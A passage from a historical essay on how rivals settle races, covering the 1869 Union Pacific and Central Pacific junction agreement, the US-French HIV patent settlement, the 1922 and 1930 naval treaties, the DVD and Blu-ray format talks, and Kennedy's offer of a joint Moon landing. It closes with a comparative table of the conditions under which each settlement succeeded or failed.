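Before anyone could lay track, graders had to prepare a level roadbed by cutting through hills and filling in ravines. The two companies' graders worked so far ahead of the track that they passed each other in Utah and kept going, preparing parallel roadbeds. The National Park Service's *Parallel Construction* puts the overlap at 250 miles, while the National Archives puts it at 100. The parallel roadbeds were not continuous, according to *Union Pacific Rails Come to Ogden* (2005), which may explain some of the difference. Trains would need only one roadbed, so much of this work was bound to be useless.

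It was also dangerous. The grades were only 100 feet apart in places, and a newspaper reporter saw Union Pacific workers cutting four feet out of a Central Pacific embankment to finish their own. Dodge writes that the Union Pacific's Irish workers set off explosives without warning the Chinese workers above them and badly hurt several. The Chinese workers eventually retaliated with a blast that buried some of the Irishmen.

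In 1867 Interior Secretary Orville Browning assumed a junction 78.295 miles east of Salt Lake City, which would have given the Union Pacific and the Central Pacific the same amount in bonds, but each company hoped for more than half. The next year Collis Huntington of the Central Pacific persuaded Browning to approve his company's line as far as Echo Canyon, over ground where the Union Pacific was already grading. According to PBS, Huntington got this approval by misrepresenting how far his company had built. Dodge, of the Union Pacific, protested publicly, and Browning backed down and agreed to have both routes examined. In January 1869 Dodge and an ally in Congress offered to meet halfway between the ends of the finished tracks, but Huntington refused.

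By April both companies had good reasons to settle. They had done shoddy work in their hurry, and a government inspection could have ruined them. The Central Pacific was short of cash and the Union Pacific was nearly broke. That May, about 300 armed workers stopped a train carrying the Union Pacific's vice-president, Thomas Durant. The company owed them four months' pay, and they held him until it sent money.

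Congress was also losing patience. In early March the new president, Ulysses Grant, told Dodge that Congress would choose a junction if the companies did not. On 15 March the House passed a resolution on the railroad by 99 votes to 32 (Voteview, *41st Congress > House > Vote 18*). The Senate was still debating it when the companies reached their own agreement.

### What the companies agreed on 9 April

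Huntington and Dodge argued through the night of 8 April in Washington and settled the next day. They agreed to treat where the rails would meet separately from who would own the track. The rails would meet at Promontory Summit, north of the Great Salt Lake, which government commissioners had already chosen. The Union Pacific would build that far, but the permanent junction would be at or near Ogden, about 56 miles to the east. The Central Pacific would buy the line in between at cost and receive the government bonds and land that went with it. Huntington said his company would lay its own track to Ogden if the Union Pacific refused to sell.

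The Central Pacific also agreed to pay half of what the Union Pacific had spent on grading between Promontory and Monument Point, further west. Congress approved the arrangement on 10 April.

On 8 April, a Union Pacific crew grading west of Promontory might still have earned the company $32,000 in bonds, plus land, for every mile. By 10 April, the agreement had ended that possibility. The payment for half the grading covered only work done by the date of the agreement, so the company would have had to bear the full cost of any further grading.

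According to the National Park Service, the Union Pacific stopped all grading west of the summit on 11 April, and the Central Pacific stopped work east of Blue Creek, on the other side of the summit, on 14 April. Dodge writes that his company abandoned its work from Promontory to Humboldt Wells in Nevada, more than 160 miles, though its crews had probably finished only part of that grade. The agreement also prevented more expensive duplication, because the finished tracks had been about to overlap, according to History Moments (2018).

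### The race to the summit

The companies kept racing to Promontory, even though the subsidy no longer depended on who got there first. The historian George Kraus thought "competition had become a habit". On 28 April Central Pacific workers laid 10 miles and 56 feet of track in 12 hours, reportedly to win a $10,000 bet with Durant. The Union Pacific was by then within eight miles of the summit, too close to beat the record. The Central Pacific reached the summit on 30 April, and the Union Pacific laid most of its last stretch on 9 May.

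The bet was a matter of pride, but some of the remaining waste was financially motivated. On the steep slope east of the summit, the Central Pacific had nearly finished an earth embankment called the Big Fill, which took 500 men and 250 teams of horses. About 150 feet away, the Union Pacific was building a wooden trestle more than 400 feet long across the same gorge. The *Alta California*, a San Francisco newspaper, lamented this because the Central Pacific had offered to let the Union Pacific use its grade. Leland Stanford, the Central Pacific's president, asked Huntington to get the Union Pacific to stop. Huntington believed the agreement already required the Union Pacific to use the Central Pacific's line, but the Union Pacific's contractors received no order to do so.

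Under the agreement, the Central Pacific had to pay the Union Pacific the cost of its road as far as Promontory, so the Union Pacific had little reason to save money on the trestle. Its crews finished the trestle on 5 May. Before the year was out, the Central Pacific had taken over the line and moved the trains to its own grade, and the trestle fell out of use, according to the National Park Service's *Deterioration of the Union Pacific Grade*. The agreement therefore ended duplicate construction where it removed the reward for building, but not where one company could still charge the other for the work.

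The words "at or near Ogden" caused another argument. The Union Pacific wanted the permanent junction as far west as possible to control more of Utah's traffic, while the Central Pacific wanted Ogden itself. The companies reached a second agreement in September and moved the terminus from Promontory to Ogden early in 1870.

### Two claims to the AIDS virus

The French-American dispute was about two achievements, either of which could count as discovering the cause of AIDS. In May 1983 Luc Montagnier's group at the Institut Pasteur in Paris reported a new virus, later called LAV, in a patient with chronically swollen lymph nodes, a condition that often came before AIDS. A year later Robert Gallo's group at the US National Cancer Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), published much stronger evidence that a virus caused the disease. Gallo's group had found a virus, which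 it called HTLV-3, in 26 of 72 people with AIDS and in none of 115 heterosexual people tested for comparison. It had also grown the virus continuously in a cell line, which produced enough for a blood test. Scientists now call both viruses HIV.

Montagnier's group had found a virus first and sent samples of it to Gallo's laboratory for research. Gallo's group had gone further toward proving that the virus caused AIDS.

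The patents came in a different order from the discoveries. The Institut Pasteur applied for an American patent on a blood test in September 1983, according to *Rosenberg's Latest Results*, a 1987 issue of the newsletter The Cancer Letter. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which runs the NIH, applied in April 1984 and received its patent in May 1985, while the French were still waiting. *A historical reflection on the discovery of human retroviruses* attributes the delay mainly to the French application, which did not show a working test.

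In December 1985 the Pasteur Institute sued the US government, alleging that the Americans had broken a contract by patenting and licensing the test. The Los Angeles Times' *French Suing U.S. in Fight for Royalties on AIDS Test* reported that millions of dollars in royalties were at stake. A court dismissed the case in July 1986, and an appeals court revived it in March 1987.

### The settlement of 1987

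President Ronald Reagan and the French prime minister, Jacques Chirac, announced a settlement on 31 March 1987. Reagan said in remarks published by the Reagan Library (1987) that the two sides would share the patent and that each would give 80 percent of its royalties to a new foundation for AIDS research. The foundation kept only a quarter of that money for its own work, or about a fifth of all the royalties, and HHS and the Pasteur divided the other three quarters equally. *The Settlement (And Thereafter)*, a chapter of a highly critical report by the staff of a US House subcommittee, points out that HHS and the Pasteur could spend their shares on anything they liked.

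The settlement also divided the credit. Montagnier and Gallo agreed to call themselves co-discoverers. The two sides accepted a seven-page chronology, with 14 pages of references, that listed important research findings by date up to March 1985. Both sides promised not to publish anything that could contradict it and withdrew their accusations of improper conduct. According to the House staff, Gallo had refused to settle without an agreed history.

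### How the agreed history came apart

HIV mutates so quickly that samples from two unrelated patients usually differ a good deal. A week after the two governments signed the settlement, Gerald Myers, who ran a database of HIV gene sequences at Los Alamos, wrote to government scientists that the American and French viruses were too alike to be independent. By the autumn of 1988 his analysis showed that Gallo's main virus had come from the French one. John Crewdson of the *Chicago Tribune* was also investigating, and the paper published his long exposé in November 1989.

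Gallo wrote in Nature in 1991 that his group had used a Pasteur virus in its blood test because of accidental contamination, and an independent study confirmed that the virus came from Pasteur. The House staff accused him of having known about the genetic match since 1984 and of misleading investigators. HHS dropped its misconduct charges against him in 1993. Gallo maintained that his laboratory had several other samples of the virus, at least one of which would have worked in the test, and that it had been the first to show that the virus caused AIDS.

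These findings reopened the question of royalties. On 8 June 1994 Harold Varmus, the NIH's director, told the Pasteur that he saw no reason to change them. According to sources who spoke to The Cancer Letter, he had not yet read an internal HHS memorandum that criticised Gallo and suggested reconsidering the royalties. By 23 June he had agreed to resume discussions, and on 11 July the two sides settled on a new formula.

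The Cancer Letter's *NIH Acknowledges Role Of Pasteur Virus In AIDS Test* (1994) gives the details. Under both formulas, each side kept 20 percent of the royalties from its own test and put the other 80 percent into a pool. The 1987 agreement gave HHS and the Pasteur equal shares of the pool, yet the Americans had received about $20 million since then and the French about $14 million. The difference came from the 20 percent that each side kept, because the American test sold much better. If both sides followed the formula exactly, these totals imply that the American test earned about 85 percent of the royalties. On that assumption, the two formulas would divide $6 million, roughly the yearly total in 1994, as follows:

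| Recipient | Share of pool, 1987 | Share of pool, 1994 | Yearly income, 1987 formula | Yearly income, 1994 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 37.5% | 25% | $2.8 million | $2.2 million |
| Institut Pasteur | 37.5% | 50% | $2.0 million | $2.6 million |
| Foundation | 25% | 25% | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

Varmus said the change corrected an imbalance in sales and had nothing to do with wrongdoing. But the NIH and HHS also officially acknowledged for the first time that American scientists had used a virus from the Pasteur to invent their test. The Pasteur's lawyer, who had been preparing further legal action, said this was the acknowledgement the institute had wanted. Gallo voted for the new formula, which was to last until the patents expired in 2002.

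The argument over credit outlasted the patents. Montagnier and his colleague Françoise Barré-Sinoussi shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in medicine with Harald zur Hausen, who had linked a different virus to cervical cancer. Lever and Berkhout (2008), in *2008 Nobel prize in Medicine for discoverers of HIV*, call Montagnier and Barré-Sinoussi "codiscoverers of HIV". The prize committee left Gallo out, but the programme of a 2025 conference, *The 29th Scientific Conference of the Society on NeuroImmune Pharmacology*, introduced him as "best known for the co-discovery of HIV".

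### Why the money was easier to divide

The railroad companies reached their agreement only a month before the rails met, when there was still some work to stop but most of the waste had already happened. They could have saved far more by settling in 1867, but each still expected to win more than half of the route, and Congress wanted them to hurry. The AIDS settlement came three years after Gallo's papers, too late to affect the search for the virus. It may have helped later research, since both sides said that more litigation would distract leading scientists from work on the disease.

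Both agreements worked fairly well for dividing money because the people who made them controlled it. Congress paid the railroad subsidies and could tie them to a junction. HHS and the Pasteur Institute owned the patents, so when one formula gave a lopsided result, they could replace it. They could not control who got credit for discovering HIV, because that depended on geneticists, reporters and a Nobel committee who were not parties to the agreement.

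Sharing credit by agreement can work. The account that Darwin's friends gave in 1858 lasted because the manuscripts supported its main claim, that Darwin and Wallace had reached the theory independently. The 1987 settlement also treated the American and French viruses as independent discoveries, but the viruses' genes showed that they were not.

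## Agreed ceilings: the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

An arms race has no finish line, and no prize that rivals can split as they can a railroad subsidy or patent royalties. In Washington in 1922, the five main naval powers instead agreed on ceilings for their battleship fleets, without declaring a winner.

The historian Christopher Hall explains in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982) why battleships were easier to limit than other warships. A battle fleet existed to deter or fight another battle fleet, so if two rivals each scrapped half their battleships, neither would be in more danger. Cruisers were smaller and often guarded merchant ships. Hunting down one raider took many cruisers, and the number a country wanted depended on the length of its trade routes as well as on its rivals' fleets.

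### The battleship race after 1918

In January 1919 Britain had 42 capital ships (battleships and the faster but more lightly armoured battlecruisers), the United States had 16 and Japan had 14. But Congress had authorised 16 more in 1916, and Japan's navy wanted a modern fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. If all three countries had completed the ships they had authorised, by 1924 Britain would have had 43, the United States 35 and Japan 22, and the American ships would have been newer and better armed than the British. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson proposed a further expansion that would have added more than 50 major ships and overtaken the British fleet, according to the U.S. Navy.

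The ships were also getting bigger. The American battleship *Delaware*, completed in 1910, displaced 20,000 tons, while the British battlecruiser *Hood*, completed in 1920, displaced 41,200. Japan was planning ships of nearly 47,000 tons with 18-inch guns. Britain's admirals wanted eight new capital ships that would cost £84 million, as much as the navy's entire budget for 1920–21. The country was deep in debt to the United States at the time.

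All three governments wanted to avoid paying for this race, but none wanted to fall behind. On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing a ten-year halt to construction. He then listed the ships he wanted each country to scrap, including 30 of America's own.

### What the Washington Treaty limited

The five powers signed the treaty in February 1922. The official text, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (UK Foreign Office, 1924), caps each country's total tonnage of capital ships and names the ships to be scrapped. In *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), arms control specialist Michael Krepon reports how much tonnage the three largest navies gave up.

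| Country | Ceiling on capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Older ships to scrap at once | Unfinished or planned ships to cancel | Tonnage given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 15 | 13 | 771,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 20 | 4 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 10 | 14 | 415,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 | – |

Under the 1922 treaty, no country could start a new capital ship until November 1931, apart from two British ships and a few French and Italian replacements. After that, a country could replace a ship only once it was 20 years old. New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty's timetable for replacing old ships would have left the United States and Britain with 15 capital ships each and Japan with nine by 1942.

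Japan had wanted seven tons for every ten American tons. It accepted six after Britain and the United States agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, which left Japan dominant in its own waters. A Japanese naval policy paper warned that if the talks failed, "a naval building competition, far keener than at present" would follow. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegates' telegrams, so Hughes knew the lowest ratio Tokyo would accept.

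A ceiling in tons also requires an agreed way of weighing ships, because a ship's displacement changes with the fuel and stores on board. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history website, the obvious method was to count a fixed fraction of a ship's fuel, water, ammunition and provisions, but the United States objected. A ship that crosses the Pacific needs more fuel than one that stays in the North Sea, so counting fuel would have used up more of a long-range navy's allowance. The treaty instead used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship fully manned and ready for sea, with ammunition, food and drinking water but without fuel or reserve boiler water.

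This gave the navies a common measure, which the two genome teams never had, though designers soon found ways around it. A layer of liquid inside the hull helps absorb the shock of a torpedo. The designers of the two new battleships the treaty allowed Britain used water that could also feed the boilers, so its weight did not count toward the limit.

### What the navies scrapped and kept

The treaty took effect in August 1923. The navies then had six months to make the listed ships unfit for war by removing their guns, ammunition and other essential equipment, and another year to sink the ships, break them up or convert them into targets. In November 1924 the US Navy sank the unfinished battleship *Washington*, which it had launched three years earlier.

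Hughes had also wanted Japan to scrap its newest battleship, the *Mutsu*, which Japanese schoolchildren had helped to pay for. Japan insisted on keeping it, so the treaty let the United States finish two more battleships and Britain build two. It also let countries convert some cancelled capital ships into aircraft carriers. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan the *Akagi* and *Kaga*.

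The treaty's savings are hard to estimate because nobody knows how many of the planned ships the governments would have paid for. Britain's admirals had wanted eight ships and got two. At the average price in their plan, the other six would have cost £63 million, but the government had so far paid only for preparatory work on four.

### Building moves to cruisers

Hughes had proposed the same ratios for smaller warships, but Britain and France refused. Admiral David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, argued that Britain's empire and trade determined how many it needed, regardless of the size of other fleets. The navies also had plenty of small ships left over from the war and were not yet competing to build more, so the negotiators saw little reason to risk the battleship agreement over them. They limited each ship to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit how many each country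 could build. Britain suggested these figures to keep its new Hawkins-class cruisers, which displaced 9,750 tons.

Most cruisers at the end of the war displaced between 3,000 and 5,000 tons and carried six-inch guns. After the treaty, navies built "Washington cruisers", which were as powerful as they could be without falling under the rules for capital ships. Their eight-inch guns fired a 250-pound shell more than 14 miles, compared with about ten miles for the 100-pound shell of a six-inch gun. Critics expect similar substitution from proposals to limit only one stage of AI training. The treaty was not the only cause, however. Cruisers were already under the same pressure to grow as battleships, and Britain had laid down the first of its large Hawkins-class cruisers in 1917.

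In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four powers to Geneva to extend the limits to smaller ships. France and Italy declined. The Americans wanted large cruisers that could operate far from their few overseas bases, while the British thought small ones were adequate and wanted many of them. The two delegations spent most of the time "talking past each other", according to Naval Gazing (2019), and the conference ended without an agreement. Hall writes that by 1929 Britain and the United States were on the brink of a cruiser race.

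That year President Herbert Hoover and his secretary of state, Henry Stimson, looked for a "yardstick" to compare cruisers of different sizes with different guns. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the world wars 1919 1939* says they never produced one, and argues that the search for a formula distracted them from the political problems.

### The London Treaty of 1930

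The five powers tried again in London in 1930. They were determined not to repeat the failure at Geneva, and the worldwide depression had left them short of money. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on ceilings for almost every kind of warship that the Washington Treaty had left free:

| Type of ship | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the US |
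|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

The treaty allowed the United States more heavy cruisers and Britain more light ones. The United States could also exchange any of its last three heavy cruisers, each of about 10,000 tons, for 15,166 tons of light cruisers. In effect, this valued a ton of heavy cruiser at about a ton and a half of light cruiser, which was the closest the treaty came to a yardstick for comparing the two types.

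The powers also extended the building holiday, agreeing to lay down no replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, again with an exception for France and Italy (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to dispose of nine more capital ships between them.

The London Treaty closed some loopholes too. The Washington Treaty had defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan had designed the *Ryujo* to weigh less and escape the ceiling on carriers. The new definition covered carriers of any size. But the limits on heavy cruisers encouraged navies to build larger light cruisers, such as the American *Brooklyn*. France and Italy did not accept ceilings on their smaller ships, because France refused to let Italy have an equal fleet. Britain therefore insisted on an "escalator clause",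 which let any of the three main powers exceed its ceilings if shipbuilding by a country not bound by them threatened its security.

### Cheating and Japan's withdrawal

Governments had to tell one another the displacement and dimensions of their new ships, but neither treaty gave anyone the right to inspect them. Hiding a battleship was almost impossible, but lying about its weight was much easier. Japan declared its Nachi and Atago cruisers at 10,000 tons, but they reportedly weighed about 3,000 tons more. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by well over 1,000 tons, and in the mid-1930s Italy began building battleships of more than 40,000 tons while reporting that they met the 35,000-ton limit.

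The navies did carry out the large, visible parts of the agreement. They scrapped the old battleships on the lists, and the three largest navies did not replace their capital ships during the long building holiday. Cheating mostly made individual ships heavier and did not restore the fleets the treaty had cancelled.

Japan's resentment of the ratios did more damage. Although the treaty declared no winner, many Japanese officers and nationalists took 5:5:3 as a ranking that put their country third. Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, disagreed. He thought the United States could outbuild Japan by far more than five to three, and called the agreement "a treaty to restrict the other parties". But the London Treaty set off a political crisis in Japan that helped weaken civilian control of the navy.

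On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty. Its delegates walked out of further talks in London in January 1936. "So now for a naval race!" the Los Angeles Times wrote, in an editorial quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Naval History*. Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker treaty that March, which limited the size of ships but not their number. The Washington and London ceilings expired on 31 December 1936. Japan had timed many new ships for completion in 1937 and was designing the Yamato class, battleships of about 66,000 tons.

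### A decade of restraint or a postponed race

Krepon calls the ten-year building holiday "a fiction" because the competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines. Judging by tonnage, only part of it seems to have moved. The cruiser ceilings that Britain, the United States and Japan accepted in 1930 totalled about 871,000 tons, including cruisers they already had. Under the 1922 treaty, the same countries had given up nearly 1.8 million tons of capital ships. Tonnage is a rough measure, since many of the scrapped ships were old, but new cruisers clearly did not replace everything the navies had scrapped or cancelled.

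Governments might have stopped building warships even without the treaties. British naval spending fell from £334 million in 1918–19 to £84 million two years later, before anyone signed a treaty. Britain and the United States also kept their smaller ships well below the London ceilings until about 1934, so those ceilings did not force them to stop. There is stronger evidence that the Washington Treaty made a difference. Congress had voted money for more of the ships in its 1916 program only months before the conference, and shipyards were working on some of the ships the treaty cancelled. Without an agreement, each country would have had a good reason to finish its ships because the others were finishing theirs.

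Critics have also blamed the treaties for leaving the United States unprepared for the Second World War. Stimson, who had led the American delegation in London, replied in 1948 that Congress and the president, not the treaty, had prevented the navy from building ships. Krepon notes that even in 1936, the United States did not plan to reach the permitted strength until 1942. Britain did lose much of its capacity to make naval guns and armour because of the long holiday in battleship building. But Hall thinks the Western navies lost little by having fewer battleships, because aircraft and submarines could now sink battleships before they came within range of each other.

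Views of the treaties differ partly over what they were supposed to achieve. A 1991 U.S. Naval Institute article called them "an instructive example of the mutual benefits of arms control at sea". The Libertarian Institute review *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025) argues that people consider the Washington Treaty a failure mainly because it did not prevent the Second World War. In the reviewer's view, John Jordan's book *Warships After Washington* makes a strong case that the treaty achieved its more limited aims. The historian Stephen Pelz, by contrast, dated the start of a new naval race to the failed talks of 1936.

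These views are compatible. The treaties held back the battleship race for about fifteen years, and the race resumed when Japan no longer wanted limits. Hall considers the 5:3 ratio "a disastrous mistake" in the Pacific, because it offended Japan while leaving it too strong for Britain or the United States to challenge near its coast. But he thinks the treaties succeeded between Britain and the United States. Britain could not afford to outbuild the Americans, and agreeing to equal fleets let it give up three centuries of naval supremacy without a ruinous race.

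## Why some rivals settled and others did not

The naval powers, the railroad companies, the element laboratories, the genome teams and the two governments in the HIV dispute all reached some kind of agreement, so these cases alone cannot show why rivals settle. A powerful outsider may have pushed both sides in most of them, but such outsiders may be just as common in races that nobody settled. Inferring the cause of settlement only from races that were settled is a mistake social scientists call selecting on the dependent variable.

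A fairer test is to compare a settled race with a similar unsettled one, and two pairs roughly fit. Largely the same electronics companies agreed on a single video disc format in 1995 but failed to agree on its successor in 2005. The United States and the Soviet Union never shared a Moon landing, but they flew a joint space mission in 1975.

### One disc in 1995

In December 1994 Sony and Philips, which had created the compact disc, announced a design for a disc that could hold a whole film. A month later an alliance led by Toshiba announced a competing design. Toshiba's backers included Time Warner, many Hollywood studios and Matsushita, the world's largest electronics company. Both sides remembered the videotape contest of the 1980s, which left owners of Sony's Betamax machines with fewer and fewer films to play. Billions of dollars in royalties were at stake, according to *Electronics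 Firms Settle Differences in Design of New CD* (Ramstad, 1995).

Computers would use the new discs too, so IBM, Apple, Microsoft and other computer companies formed a group, chaired by the IBM researcher Alan Bell, to examine both designs. In May 1995 they published nine requirements, the first of which was a single format. They said they would not choose between the two designs. In August, according to Tech Monitor, they reported that either design could meet the technical requirements with some more work, but that the first requirement would not be met while there were two formats.

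IBM was less neutral in private. Wolpin (2007) writes in *The History of DVD (Part 2)* that by late July Bell was so disgusted by the lack of compromise that he let everyone know IBM was ready to endorse Toshiba's design. Sony then agreed to merge the designs on condition that the new disc used Sony's method of encoding data, which IBM considered better anyway.

Toshiba's allies now had less reason to compromise, because they seemed to be winning. At a meeting in Hawaii in September, they argued that Sony's encoding would waste more than a quarter of a gigabyte. Bell thought nobody in the computer industry cared about that, and IBM told all the companies that it would endorse the compromise. Toshiba's alliance voted five to two to accept, then talked for eight hours until the vote was unanimous. IBM had also used its endorsement to change Sony's position that summer.

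The companies could merge the designs because each design had separable parts. The DVD combined Toshiba's structure, two thin discs bonded together, with Sony's encoding. It held 4.7 gigabytes, less than Toshiba's design but more than Sony's. The Los Angeles Times' *Agreement Reached on a New Format for Video* (1995) noted that the companies had not decided how to divide the patent royalties. They never agreed on a single licence covering everyone's patents, the trade publication TWICE reported, but the format still succeeded.

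The settlement also seems to have slowed the race. Toshiba's side had planned to launch in June 1996, and TWICE expected the compromise to delay this by at least six months. The first players went on sale in Japan in November 1996 and in the United States in early 1997. A separate dispute over copy protection caused some of the delay, but neither side had to fear that the other would use the time to sell an incompatible disc.

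### Two discs in 2005

Sony and Toshiba each announced a high-definition successor to the DVD in 2002, and early in 2005 they began talks on merging the two formats. Sony's Blu-ray disc could hold 50 gigabytes and Toshiba's HD DVD 30, but factories could make HD DVDs on their existing DVD machines. GameSpot's *Kutaragi* (2005) reported that Sony cared most about capacity and Toshiba about cost.

The talks stalled on 16 May. CDRinfo's *Next-gen DVD talks collapse* (2005) reported that Toshiba's executives objected to the assumption that a merged format would use Blu-ray's structure, which put the data under a cover layer 0.1 millimetres thick. They said they might accept that structure if it became cheap and reliable enough to manufacture. In 1995 Sony had given up its disc structure and kept its encoding, but ten years later neither Sony nor Toshiba would give up its structure.

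Product schedules also made compromise harder. In June Ken Kutaragi, who ran Sony's games business, said that planning for the PlayStation 3 had forced him to choose a disc format, and he chose Blu-ray. As the talks went on, each side designed more products around its own format.

This time the outsiders took different sides. In September Microsoft and Intel joined the HD DVD group, although Microsoft (2005) still called a single format "an ideal solution" in its announcement. Microsoft also had a games console competing with Sony's. Apple, Hewlett-Packard and Dell backed Blu-ray, and the film studios were split too, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, Intel Back HD DVD* (2005). In *Why are some coalitions more successful than others in setting standards*, M'Chirgui, Chanel and Calcei (2010) count 125 companies that supported only Blu-ray, 70 that supported only HD DVD and 66 that supported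 both.

Invention & Technology's *DVD Takes The Day* attributes the failure to the lack of an "objective and powerful mediator" like IBM. That is probably part of the explanation, but Sony was also in a stronger position than in 1995, when it faced an alliance backed by most of Hollywood. By 2005 several big studios backed Sony and it had its own games console, so it had less reason to accept a compromise based partly on a rival's design.

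Both formats went on sale in 2006, and many consumers bought neither. In November 2007 Sony's chief executive, Howard Stringer, called the contest a "stalemate" and said he wished he could go back and unite the formats, TechRadar reported. CDRinfo's *Sony Sees 'Stalemate' in High-def Format War* reports that he also said winning was mostly a matter of prestige.

In January 2008 Warner, until then the only studio releasing films in both formats, announced that it would drop HD DVD. Toshiba abandoned the format on 19 February, and its president gave Warner's decision as the reason, according to Stereophile's *Blu-ray the Winner*. Warner had leverage over both sides, as IBM had in 1995, but IBM used its leverage before either side had a product on sale, when the engineers could still change the design. By 2008 both formats were already on sale, so Warner could only choose between them.

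### A race to the Moon that nobody shared

On 20 April 1961, eight days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, President John F. Kennedy was looking for a finish line that favoured the United States. In his *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), he asked Lyndon Johnson to survey the American space effort and report whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win".

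In his letter *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961), the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun judged the United States' chances of beating the Soviets to several goals in space. He did not think it had a good chance of being first to put a crewed laboratory in orbit, because the Soviets could do so that year. He thought it had "a sporting chance" of being first to send a crew around the Moon, though the Soviets could go sooner if they did without the safe way to abort the flight that NASA's rules required. He gave it "an excellent chance" of being first to land people on the Moon, because a landing required a rocket about ten times as powerful as the best Soviet one, and he thought neither country had such a rocket.

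In *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, Dryden estimated for NASA that aiming for a Moon landing in 1967, instead of after 1970, would raise the cost of the ten-year space programme from $22.3 billion to $33.7 billion. He attributed the increase largely to doing the work in less time.

Kennedy announced the goal on 25 May. Within two weeks, at a summit in Vienna, he privately proposed to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that their countries go to the Moon together. Khrushchev reportedly said no, then asked "Why not?", and then said that disarmament had to come first, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the U.S. and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025).

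Kennedy made the offer publicly at the United Nations on 20 September 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis and a few weeks after the two countries signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Smith (1963), in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*, reported that day that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, called the speech "very good". But the Soviet government made no commitment.

The offer caused Kennedy more trouble at home. The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* reports that a congressman who oversaw human spaceflight asked whether the president was abandoning his goal. A House subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's budget from the $5.7 billion Kennedy had requested to $4.2 billion. Some members of Congress saw less reason to fund a joint expedition than the race they had been paying for.

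Alton Frye, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, identified several practical problems with a joint Moon landing at the time. The Soviets could learn much about American technology from trade advertisements and technical reports, but the Americans knew too little about the Soviet programme to judge what it could contribute. He thought combining the two countries' hardware would probably delay a landing until well into the 1970s and cost more in the long run. Frye doubted that the Soviets would use talks to slow the Americans down while carrying on alone, because he did not think they were making a substantial effort to land anyone on the Moon.

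He seems to have been right. The historian Asif Siddiqi told The Space Review that the Soviet government made a crewed Moon landing a national priority only on 3 August 1964. Kennedy had offered to cooperate before the Soviets were fully committed to the race.

Even so, the offer might have led to a joint project. Khrushchev's son Sergei later wrote that his father was generally receptive, and the two of them thought working together would save money and protect Soviet prestige. The Soviet missile forces strongly opposed it. In November 1963 Kennedy ordered NASA to suggest joint projects, but he was assassinated ten days later. Khrushchev had no personal relationship with Kennedy's successor, Johnson, and fell from power the following year.

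American astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969. Six years later, American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit after their crews had trained together. By then the race to the Moon was over, and the joint flight was a much smaller project with no prize for coming first. Relations between the two governments had also improved, so the flight does not show that they could have shared a landing in the 1960s.

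### Comparing the conditions

In several of the disputes described earlier, the rivals tried and failed to settle before they succeeded. Comparing the two attempts is useful because the rivals were the same both times.

| Attempt | Outsider with leverage over both sides | Prize that rivals could divide | Doubt about who would win | Rising costs of the quarrel | Achievement others could check | Agreement |
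|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video disc, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Expected | Yes | Yes |
| High-definition disc, 2005 | No | Partly | Yes | Expected | Yes | No |
| Moon landing, 1963 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joint space flight, 1975 | No | No prize | No race | No race | Yes | Yes |
| Genome data, 1999 | No | Partly | Yes | Some | Partly | No |
| Genome announcement, 2000 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
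| Heavy elements, 1974 | Weak | Yes | Yes | Little | Partly | No |
| Heavy elements, 1985–91 | Weak | Yes | Yes | Little | Partly | Mostly |
| Railroad, January 1869 | Not yet used | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Railroad, April 1869 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HIV patents, 1987 | Partly | Money, not credit | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Yes |
| Battleships, 1922 | No | Yes | Little | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
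| Cruisers, 1927 | No | Partly | Unclear | Little | Mostly | No |
| Cruisers, 1930 | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

An outsider helps most when it is willing to use its leverage. The computer companies urged a single format for months with little effect, and Sony moved only when IBM threatened to back Toshiba. Congress controlled the railroad subsidies all along, but the companies settled only after it began choosing a junction for them. But the naval powers settled without an outsider, so rivals can sometimes reach agreement by themselves.

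The agreements generally divided credit, money, tonnage or parts of a design. Talks often failed over things that were harder to split, such as exclusive rights to data or the structure of a disc. But this distinction is easier to draw in hindsight, once someone has found a way to divide the prize. The genome teams could not agree on data rights in 1999, so in 2000 they left those out and shared the credit. Whether rivals settle may depend less on the kind of prize than on whether they can find a part of it to divide.

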